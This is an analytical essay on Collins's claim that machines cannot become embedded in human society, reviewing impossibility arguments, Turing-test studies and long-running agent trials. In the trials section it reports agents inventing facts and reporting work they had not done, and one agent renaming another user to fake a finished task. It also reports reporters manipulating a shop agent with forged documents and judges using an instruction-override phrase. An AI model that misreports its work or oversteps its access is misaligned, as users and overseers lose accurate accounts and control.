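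Problems of this type are hard in general, but whether a particular party is hard to plan depends on its rules. Similarly, whether a machine can learn human behaviour depends on the structure of that behaviour, which the theorem leaves out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that this structure makes the problem easy, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

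The theorem isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task either. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's job easier by supplying perfect data, but they made it harder by requiring a method that works on every efficiently sampleable distribution, including ones in which people behave like a cipher. A real engineer only needs a method that works on actual human behavior.

### Could someone repair it?

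Van Rooij and colleagues could point out that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy considers this restriction far too weak, because it still allows distributions in which people mostly talk in strings that no language permits. His objection does not seem to have changed van Rooij's mind, since she was still describing AI systems as decoys in 2026.

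Guerzhoy thinks a correct proof would have to overcome several obstacles, including the need for a precise definition of human-like behaviour. A loose description such as "what people do" may be good enough for judging a conversation, but nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution defined that way. The embedding claim has the same problem with the word "embedded".

The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to try some kinds of pattern before others. A method that tried every possible program would make no useful progress on photographs. Convolutional networks do well with them because they are designed to detect a pattern, such as a cat, wherever it appears in the picture. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. We may never find it, but nobody has proved that it doesn't exist.

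Children are a reason to think that it does. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, from far less language than a model is trained on. Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation. On that assumption, a child is a computer that starts with a suitable bias and learns from a feasible number of examples. Evolution took a very long time to produce that bias, so engineers might find it impractical to discover, but showing this would require an argument about evolution and engineering.

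Another way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that really is like a cipher. People can carry out complicated calculations, some of which are practically impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary procedures in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the written steps might make the procedure easy to learn. He also points out that the unlearnable part has to be interesting. No machine can predict the messages that someone encrypts with a secret list of random digits, but it wouldn't need to, because that person's neighbours can't predict them either and are still fully embedded in society.

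Even a repaired proof might not apply to the kind of machine Collins has in mind, because Ingenia only collects examples, whereas someone in a conversation can also ask questions. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner who can ask questions and have his guesses corrected can efficiently work out the rules of any finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Under standard assumptions about ciphers, no efficient method can do this from random examples alone.

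### Averages over time and averages over people

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, so if nobody can build an adequate model of something, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings and act differently in different contexts. A person living in a society is a complex system. The formal core of their argument is that such systems are not ergodic.

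A system is ergodic if it has no separate regions that it can never leave. More exactly, suppose a rule moves the system from one state to the next without changing the overall probability of any set of states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that the rule maps onto itself has a probability of either 0 or 1. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average over time equals the average over all possible states:

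(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n → E[X] as n grows

Here X₁, X₂ and so on are measurements of one system at successive moments, and E[X] is the average measurement over all the system's possible states, weighted by their probability.

Landgrebe and Smith use the example of a bottle of water at rest. If we followed one molecule for long enough, it would spend equal time in equal-sized parts of the bottle. We would learn the same thing from one look at where all the molecules are. If we put a watertight partition across the middle, the system stops being ergodic, because a molecule that starts on the left stays there, and we learn nothing about the right side by following it.

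They also borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of this, about 0.949, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

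| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | About £13,150 | 52p |

After two rounds, one player in four has £225, two have £90 and one has £36. The average is above £100, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, only the 14 per cent or so of players who have won at least 56 times are ahead. A few enormous fortunes keep the average high. Anyone who used the average to predict their own result would almost certainly lose their money.

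The gamble shows why an average over many people shouldn't be applied to one person, but it is easy to model. A network that saw the results of a few hundred rounds could learn that the two factors are about equally common, and anyone who knows this can work out both columns of the table. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable. Landgrebe and Smith accept that we can't generalise from the example to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns that make it simple. In that case the lack of patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, would make human behaviour impossible to model, and they would have to show that human behaviour lacks them. But people greet one another, queue, apologise and complain about the weather in much the same way from one year to the next.

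### From a changing world to an impossible machine

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity with machine learning through the way engineers train networks. Training reduces the average error on a set of examples,

R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]/n

where f is the network, each x is an input, each y is the right output, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the right one. The engineers hope that the average error on new examples will be about the same. Statistical theory supports that hope if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. If they come from a different one, a low training error guarantees nothing. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life keeps producing different ones, so it is impossible to sample it adequately.

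They are right that the guarantee disappears, but a machine can succeed without one. Someone who has run a village shop for thirty years has no guarantee that tomorrow's customers will behave like yesterday's, and some will use words she has never heard. She will probably manage anyway, because the new customers resemble the old ones in many ways and she can ask what they mean.

People therefore face the same problem as machines, since each person sees a tiny sample of a changing world and has to act in situations that have never occurred before. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can do this, and they call the ability to respond well to such situations without preparation intelligence. They also think the mind is entirely physical. So they accept that a physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world, and they need to explain why a trained network could not be another such system. They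 argue that engineers would first need a model of the person. But evolution produced people without a model of anything.

The formula also describes a network that learns first and works afterwards, so the argument is much weaker against one that continues to take in information while it works. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and each person gets one coin for life. Half of all tosses are heads, but no individual coin lands heads half the time, so the process isn't ergodic. A program that relies on the overall average can only guess, but one that watches the first ten tosses will almost always identify its coin and can then predict about 90 per cent of the rest.

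Landgrebe and Smith could answer that society keeps inventing new kinds of coin. A program that knew only the two original kinds might then go badly wrong unless it noticed the new kind and learned about it. Continual learning is therefore important, but the difficulties engineers have had with it are practical. Landgrebe and Smith ask whether a learning system could stay reliable as its surroundings keep changing, and they "remain confident" that it could not. The whole argument depends on that answer, which they present as a conviction, not a theorem.

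In their book, they also argued that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results diverge exponentially from reality. Like LeCun's argument about compounding errors, this assumes that nothing corrects the errors. An error that doubles every day never exceeds 2 per cent if someone brings it back to 1 per cent every morning. Weather forecasters rely on regular corrections, and so do people in conversation when they listen to each answer before speaking again.

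### Does the machine have to model the whole person?

Landgrebe and Smith think a machine would have to reproduce the whole human system, because even a partial disturbance, such as neurological disease or intoxication, impairs a person's behaviour. But this doesn't show that a different kind of machine would need all the same parts, just as a petrol car's need for spark plugs doesn't show that an electric car needs them.

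The most detailed reply is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person (producing the same kind of behaviour by any method) from emulating one (reproducing the internal process too). He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that the machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. This agrees with Collins's definition of Level III.

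The machine may not have to predict exactly what people will do, either. When a neighbour asks Mrs Jones about her weekend, neither the neighbour nor anyone else can predict exactly what she will say. A machine in her place would only have to say something that a person might say. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this by giving each situation a set of acceptable behaviours, whereas Landgrebe and Smith often write as if the machine had to predict what one particular person would do.

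Rapaport also argues that a complete model might be a hindrance. The temperature and pressure of the gas in a balloon are far more useful to a balloonist than the position of every atom. People ignore most of what reaches their senses for the same reason. They drive cars, treat patients and bring up children with incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes, so a Level III machine would not have to do any better.

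How complete a model has to be is partly an empirical question, and some evidence arrived soon after Landgrebe and Smith published their book. In the first edition (2022), they wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport noted a year later that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Landgrebe and Smith had also predicted that inadequate models would fail to understand puns and would answer urgent cries for help with routine questions. People can make both mistakes too, so a useful test would compare how often people and models make them.

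Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax. That description is fair, but it makes their position harder to defend, because if a partial model can do this much, they have to say what partial models can't do and why that includes embedding. They also argue that machines can't acquire practical intelligence, which guides much of what people do without their noticing, because nobody could ever supply the training data. This resembles Collins's argument about tacit knowledge and has the same weakness, which is that machines can learn from more than text. It also isn't clear how much practical intelligence a Level III machine would need to talk.

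### What a large enough network can represent

Some defenders of AI try to refute Landgrebe and Smith mathematically. One argument uses the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. These theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as we like to any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, if the layer has enough units. Roughly, each hidden unit can add a step to the output at a different place. About 50 steps are enough to stay within 0.01 of a line that rises from 0 to 1, and more steps bring the output closer. These defenders conclude that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what he does, some network can come close to it.

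Landgrebe and Smith reply, much as Marcus did in 2018, that even if the right network exists, training may never find it. This is correct and enough to defeat the argument.

Their other replies are less convincing. They say that the theorems apply to a fixed function over a fixed range, while real situations keep changing and there may be no stable function to learn. But some of the change disappears if the input includes the context. The right answer to "Who won the match?" changes every week, but it stays the same if the question always comes with a particular week's sports pages. A network can therefore learn a stable way of using information that keeps changing. It is uncertain how far this works for jokes, manners and loyalties, which may have no equivalent of the sports pages.

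### Simulating a brain

The other argument against Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. The original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can calculate anything a person could by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain.

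Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain would require the equations that govern it and its exact starting state. That means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all this. Finally, they say that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

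The second reply is good, because a simulation that nobody can set up doesn't help engineers, and nobody is trying to improve language models by tracking the particles in a brain anyway. The third sets too high a standard, since a person is also only one course of events and can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated brain could talk to people and learn from them as its original did, it would be embedded by performance, no matter what it failed to predict.

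Their answer to the physicists also shows what kind of impossibility they mean. They call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that no machine could ever achieve general intelligence. But they also say that in-principle simulation is compatible with their view, because they deny only that anyone can obtain the necessary models in practice. On the scale of five strengths, this makes theirs a claim about feasible resources. To support it, they would need to show how much an adequate model must contain and why nobody could ever collect that much. The figure of 10²⁶ particles does not show this, because it applies only to copying a brain exactly.

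### "Not yet" and "not ever"

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith move between two meanings of "cannot". They give evidence that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and conclude that nobody ever could. He points to their own wording, which often refers to "known" or "existing" mathematics. They claim the impossibility is mathematical and compare it with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He did this by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction, and Landgrebe and Smith have no equivalent proof.

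Landgrebe and Smith also reject the possibility that new mathematics could solve the problem. They argue that it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that some of the specialists whose account of complex systems Landgrebe and Smith use disagree with them and describe such systems as algorithmic. Engineers also don't always need a full mathematical model of what they build. People have built many steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith include among their examples of things we can't analyse completely.

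Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of human thought is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. This standard is reasonable for his question, but the embedding claim could be true even if all human thought were computable. Deep learning might be a bad way of finding the right program, or might need an impractical amount of resources to find it.

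He also says that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at best, something narrower, that statistical modelling with neural networks will not be enough by itself, and he thinks many people in the field would agree. He would add programs that handle memory, reasoning and common sense explicitly, or perhaps a new kind of learning in which a machine grows up among people, as Turing suggested in 1950. This narrower conclusion is close to the embedding claim, but it doesn't follow from ergodicity, because people, like networks, have no guarantee of success in a changing world.

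## How do present systems do on severe Turing tests and in long-running social roles?

No one has proved the embedding claim either way, so the way to test it is to put machines among people and observe how well they do. Researchers have asked judges to tell machines from people in conversation, and companies and others have given machines jobs, some lasting months.

### What makes a Turing test severe?

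A machine can pass an ordinary Turing test because the judges are careless or have too little time. Collins wants a long test with skilled judges and varied questions, in which the judges also give the machine damaged or context-dependent language to repair. Many of the examples in his book involve editing text, which depends on context more than it seems to. For instance, an editor should correct "sandwhich" on a café's menu but leave it in a customer's letter complaining about the menu's spelling.

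The questions also have to be new. Collins noted that he was making the trophy sentence easier for machines that learn from the internet just by describing it.

Collins also rules out passing the test through tricks. In 2014 the organisers of a London competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. Collins dismisses such announcements as nonsense.

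### Collins among the physicists

Collins took a test of this kind himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports that seven said they could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

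Collins could not do the calculations or help build a detector. He had learned the subject by talking to physicists, beginning with eight interviews in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. The game is a good model for testing a machine because it compares what a newcomer can say after long immersion with what a member can say.

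The judges were highly skilled, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions. All nine read the same seven pairs of answers, so this was a single trial with nine judges.

In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. The markers gave each answer between one and four points without knowing who had written it. The table shows the average total out of 32 for each group.

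| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists could tell who knew the field, but the social scientists who marked the answers gave everyone much the same score. If a machine had fooled only those social scientists, we would have learned very little about its competence in physics.

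By 2015 Collins was going to only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and his knowledge had become dated. When he was asked what a detector gains from being underground, he thought the main benefit was escaping small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. Physicists had thought so ten years earlier, but by then they considered ripples in the ground the serious problem. He could have caught up on the physics in a short conversation, but catching up on the people was harder. The emails he had saved from the first two days after a promising signal arrived that September came from 45 senders, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take an argument because he didn't know the sender.

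A language model that stops learning at release has the same problem, and a test of old questions would not reveal it.

### Five minutes, then fifteen

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiments. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The first study used 126 psychology students in San Diego, and the second used 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, and a typical judge sent only about four messages to each side.

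Jones and Bergen gave every language model some background, including recent news, and told it to convince the judge that it was human. They told some models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games.

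| Machine | Told to play a young introvert? | Judged to be the human, 5-minute games | Judged to be the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

This was a large change from earlier experiments of this type, in which judges identified older models as machines more than 90 per cent of the time. The judges were not simply guessing, since they usually recognised ELIZA. But GPT-4o, without the instructions about slang and shyness, did no better than ELIZA. Some judges had mistaken ELIZA for the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from AI. The result of a Turing test therefore depends partly on what the judges think machines are like.

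Jones and Bergen ran 15-minute games to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 people from Prolific took part, and a typical judge sent each side about 11 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that this makes it unclear whether any difference from the five-minute results came from the model or the extra time.

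The comparison is cleaner for LLaMA, because the same model played the five-minute and longer games with the same instructions. Against judges recruited through Prolific, it won 65 per cent of the five-minute games and 56 per cent of the longer ones. Collins would expect a fall, but one this large would happen by chance about one time in nine if the extra time made no difference.

Jones and Bergen took the five minutes from Turing, but he probably didn't mean it as a condition of the test. *Who are you?* (2026), which tests how well models imitate particular people, says that the figure belongs to a separate prediction he made about the machines of around 2000. Even fifteen minutes is very short compared with the time Collins has in mind.

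The instructions to play a shy young person are a little like Eugene Goostman's pose as a Ukrainian boy. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks can't explain everything, because to pass, a machine has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. That is a good answer to the comparison with Goostman, a program that never had to beat anyone. But the people in these games weren't told to play a part, and Jones and Bergen admit that those people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

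GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is also too high for a perfect imitation, which judges would pick as the human about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73 per cent of the games, so the judges noticed some difference between the machine's conversation and the people's but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen (2026) report that Finnish judges did not catch ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had recorded in advance a prediction that the judges would. They expected a model to do worse outside the United States, because Finnish makes up much less of the training data than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

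Thirty-six people took part, each acting as a judge in one game and as the human respondent in another. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and prompted it to write its own instructions. The resulting instructions described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who would use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human respondent's.

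They measured the judges' success with a ratio that researchers also use when people imitate other people:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if all the judges are right and 0 if they do no better than chance. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, giving a ratio of 0.03. The nine physicists who judged Collins would have a ratio of −0.22.

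The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone played two parts at once and the average judge asked only five questions, so the test was less like Collins's conditions than its length suggests. The number of games was also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If judges always made a decision, a ratio of 0.36 would mean they were right 68 per cent of the time. There was also no weaker machine, such as ELIZA, to show whether these judges could detect any machine at all.

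Even so, the prediction failed. Language usually gives people away when they try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to, but here judges who relied on it were wrong more often than right. In 23 of their decisions after individual questions, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Two of these decisions were correct, 15 incorrect and 6 undecided. In one case, the human advised their ten-year-old self to take up exercise and buy Bitcoin at 18, but the judge took the machine's answer for the human one because it had a missing comma and a slangy verb form.

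Earlier research had found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as members of the Finnish majority. The judges in that research were looking for an outsider, while the judges of ChatGPT were looking for a machine, so the results don't show that ChatGPT is more Finnish than they are. But ChatGPT's result counts against the idea that a machine has to live somewhere to learn how people talk there.

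### What would a better judge notice?

A judge who had learned from these results could do much better. In the Finnish test, treating colloquial language as a sign of the machine would have corrected those 15 wrong decisions. The advantage would last only until someone told the model to write more formally. Because judges and machines can both adapt, an experiment with untrained judges shows only how well those judges could identify the machines of the time.

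Other programs can already find differences that people overlook. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of conversations, only one of which was between two people, and asked them to pick it out. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent. The machines' side of these conversations therefore still contained clues, though these may have had nothing to do with understanding society. A severe test should ideally show whether the clues reflect a lack of such understanding, because a judge who catches a machine by its lack of typing errors has learned nothing about whether it understands people.

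The most promising clue in Jones and Bergen's experiments has more to do with repair. Judges were most likely to be right when they typed nonsense words or random keys, or used a standard phrase for getting round a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. A person who receives a line of random letters has to guess what happened at the other end, and might ask whether it was typed by accident. Random letters are close to the damaged language that Collins wants in the test. But few judges tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen warn that those who did may simply have been better judges.

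Most judges made the test easier for the machine. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at telling the machine from the human. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love and feeling the wind on their faces, so language models have plenty of text on such experiences to learn from.

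Judges who share a way of life with the real person may ask better questions. The students in San Diego could ask about slang and places to eat on campus, and they caught the machines more often than the people from Prolific did. They still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This suggests that a group with a strong shared practice is harder to fool. It doesn't show that a model would have to climb to learn such talk, since on Collins's account a person could learn it from climbers without climbing.

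Speech is another weak point. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk. Human judges correctly classified 84 per cent of the conversations between a person and a machine, and 70 per cent of those between two people. A machine that is easy to recognise by its voice might still understand everything people say to it. Spoken tests are still useful because much of what people repair for one another in conversation is mumbling and interruption, which typed tests leave out.

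None of these experiments used trained judges or experts on how language models fail. Jones and Bergen's judges were no more accurate if they knew more about language models or used chatbots often, but neither is the same as practising with feedback. Jones and Bergen suggest such practice, expert judges and sessions of an hour or more as future work. So deep learning has produced systems that pass a standard Turing test, a considerable success for incremental progress, but these experiments don't show how they would do on a severe one.

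### A month in charge of a shop

A Turing test ends when the judge decides, but a machine in a job deals with people who come back the next day and remember what happened. It therefore has more opportunity to learn their ways and to annoy them.

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's own report, gives an unflattering account of how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers on the office's messaging system. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, filled the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

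Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and started a service for advance orders after an employee suggested it. But it lost money, and the value of the business fell from about 1,000 dollars to under 800. When someone offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others joined in the joke. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

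The discounts are the best evidence on whether Claudius learned from the people around it. Employees kept talking it into price cuts, and it offered a special discount to Anthropic's staff. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic's staff, it agreed and announced that it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again. A new shop assistant might make the same mistake in the first week, but would probably remember a customer's explanation of it.

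On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people told it that it had no body, it tried to contact the company's security staff. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fools' Day, which it used to explain its behaviour, although nobody had played a joke on it.

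People did most of the repair in this trial. They told Claudius when it had made something up, explained its customers to it and put up with its answers. They also bore the consequences, because the money was not Claudius's and being dismissed would not have mattered to it. Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claudius to run such a business, but later gave it more shops to run.

### Newer models and a manager

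Anthropic's second report, published in December 2025, covers newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools for tracking stock and customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. The manager helped less than expected, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

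The improvement is real, but much of it came from engineers who studied the earlier mistakes and changed the system, whereas a newcomer learns how an office works by being there. The core rule allows this kind of progress, so it doesn't support Collins's argument if enough of it eventually produces a machine that no longer needs engineers to correct its mistakes.

The remaining mistakes were often about rules that adults in the society know, or know to check. When an employee of the company that owns the shop reported thefts, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at 10 dollars an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius was also ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The onion mistake counts for little because very few people know about that law, so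 the job offer is the more revealing of the two.

The system faced a harder test at the end of 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* had a version of the shop in its newsroom for several weeks and the staff tried to manipulate it. They persuaded it to give its stock away, and it ordered a games console and a live fish. After Anthropic sent the version with a manager, a reporter presented forged board documents removing the manager from its post, and the prices went back to zero. The newspaper reported that the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

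The journalists were independent of Anthropic, which makes this a useful check on its reports. But they were trying to break the system, and few new shopkeepers face a whole office doing that. A person in the job would still have had the advantage of realizing that her customers were playing a game with her, and the next forged document would then have been much less likely to fool her.

### Artificial colleagues

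Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software company for *TheAgentCompany* (2024). Agents used the company's files, websites and chat system to attempt 175 tasks of the kind that programmers, accountants and personnel staff do. The best agent initially completed 24 per cent, and a later model about 30 per cent.

Some of the failures were social. In one task, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, and the agent treated the job as finished without contacting her. In another, an agent couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to match. But the colleagues in this company were also language models, and each task started afresh. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have had to repair the agent's behaviour over time, or whether the agent would have learned from them.

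The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to a real company. In a 2025 article for *Wired*, he described founding a start-up whose other executives and employees were all AI agents with names, voices and email accounts. With help from a student, he gave each agent a document to store its memories. The agents regularly reported work they had not done, including user tests. These false reports went into their memories, and the agents later repeated them as facts.

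Ratliff once asked the agents about their weekends, and some claimed to have been hiking. He joked that this sounded like a company outing and went back to work. The agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning the outing, which used up the credit he had bought to run them. Any one of those messages might have passed in a Turing test, but the agents missed that their boss had made a joke and that the conversation was over.

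After about three months the company had a working prototype of a website. Ratliff had done the repair, mostly by starting and stopping the agents and checking what they told him. His account is of a single company, which he designed partly to write about, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. But it does describe a kind of mistake that a 15-minute session would be unlikely to reveal.

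### Months in public

Agents have also spent long periods among people who were not their employers. In April 2025 the non-profit organisation Sage started the AI Village, in which several models from different companies each had a computer and shared a group chat that the public could watch. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. They raised about 2,000 dollars in 30 days, working a few hours a day. Visitors to the chat helped them with obstacles but also distracted them. Later the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park. While planning it, they referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. The gathering drew 23 people, but a human volunteer had to run it.

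The village continued into 2026 with newer models, which makes it one of the longest trials of its kind. But the agents spent most of their working time talking to one another and using websites. Their contact with people came mostly from visitors, so the village is a poor test of whether a machine can learn the ways of a human group.

In a much less welcome experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The experiment ran for about four months from late 2024, and the forum's members did not know about it. Some comments claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim. The researchers checked each comment before posting it, and they trained one version of the model on comments that had previously succeeded in the forum. Members credited the accounts with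 changing their views more than a hundred times.

This is stronger evidence of acceptance than a Turing test in one respect, because the members didn't know they were judging anything. It is weaker in another, because they weren't looking for a machine. They also saw the accounts' comments one at a time and had little reason to remember the accounts from week to week. The model had learned the forum's style before it posted there, and the researchers could drop a comment that didn't fit.

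When the experiment became public in April 2025, the members complained to the university, and Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action against the researchers. People blamed the researchers rather than the language model. The accounts had the standing of members only while people thought a person was behind them.

### What nobody has measured

The Turing tests had independent judges but ended within two hours. The trials lasted weeks or months, but the people who built or hosted the systems usually assessed them, mostly by counting money, finished tasks or votes. None of them put a machine in one human group for months and then asked independent judges whether it had taken up that group's understandings, and none compared the machine with a human newcomer who joined at the same time. Without that comparison, we can't tell which of Claudius's mistakes came from being a machine and which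 from being new.

Nearly all of the trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and the difference between the two rounds of the shop trial shows how much can change in under a year. The models' failures are reasonable evidence that those systems were not embedded in society, but weak evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026.

Repair would be fairly easy to measure. The messages between Claudius and its customers must show each time someone had to rephrase a request or correct an invented fact, and each time Claudius made sense of a muddled order without asking. Weekly counts of both would show whether the asymmetry that defines Level II shrank as the agent gained experience in the office. Anthropic's two reports include profits and anecdotes, but not these counts.

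## What evidence would refute the claim?

To refute the embedding claim, someone would have to show that a machine is fully embedded in human society and that engineers reached it by incremental steps from the techniques in use at a stated date. Collins denies only that a computer will become embedded "as a result of incremental progress based on current techniques" (quoted in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*). An embedded machine with an unknown history would therefore not yet refute the claim.

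A record benchmark score shows neither of these things. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a collection of very hard academic questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the exam's makers as claiming that a high score would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and knowledge of current science. That claim is modest, and a question with one checkable answer leaves the machine little to repair. Collins and Thorne also regard small differences on standardised tests as irrelevant to their argument. This is fair, but it means that a slightly lower score can't support their argument either.

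Commercial success shows only that people find a product worth paying for. Pocket calculators sold very well even though their owners had to decide how to round the results sensibly. A short Turing test is better evidence because it involves conversation, but it ends before the machine has to take up anything new. Record scores, sales figures and conversations also don't show how engineers trained the machine. A judge could ask the machine, but its answer would be poor evidence.

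### Which result would refute which claim?

| What happens | Fluency claim | Embedding claim |
|---|---|---|
| A machine becomes embedded by incremental steps | Stands | Refuted |
| A machine passes a severe Turing test without being embedded | Refuted | Stands |
| A machine becomes embedded after a real change of technique | Stands | Stands |
| A machine becomes embedded, but its makers keep the method secret | Stands | Undecided |
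| Machines keep failing | Stands | Stands, perhaps with more support |

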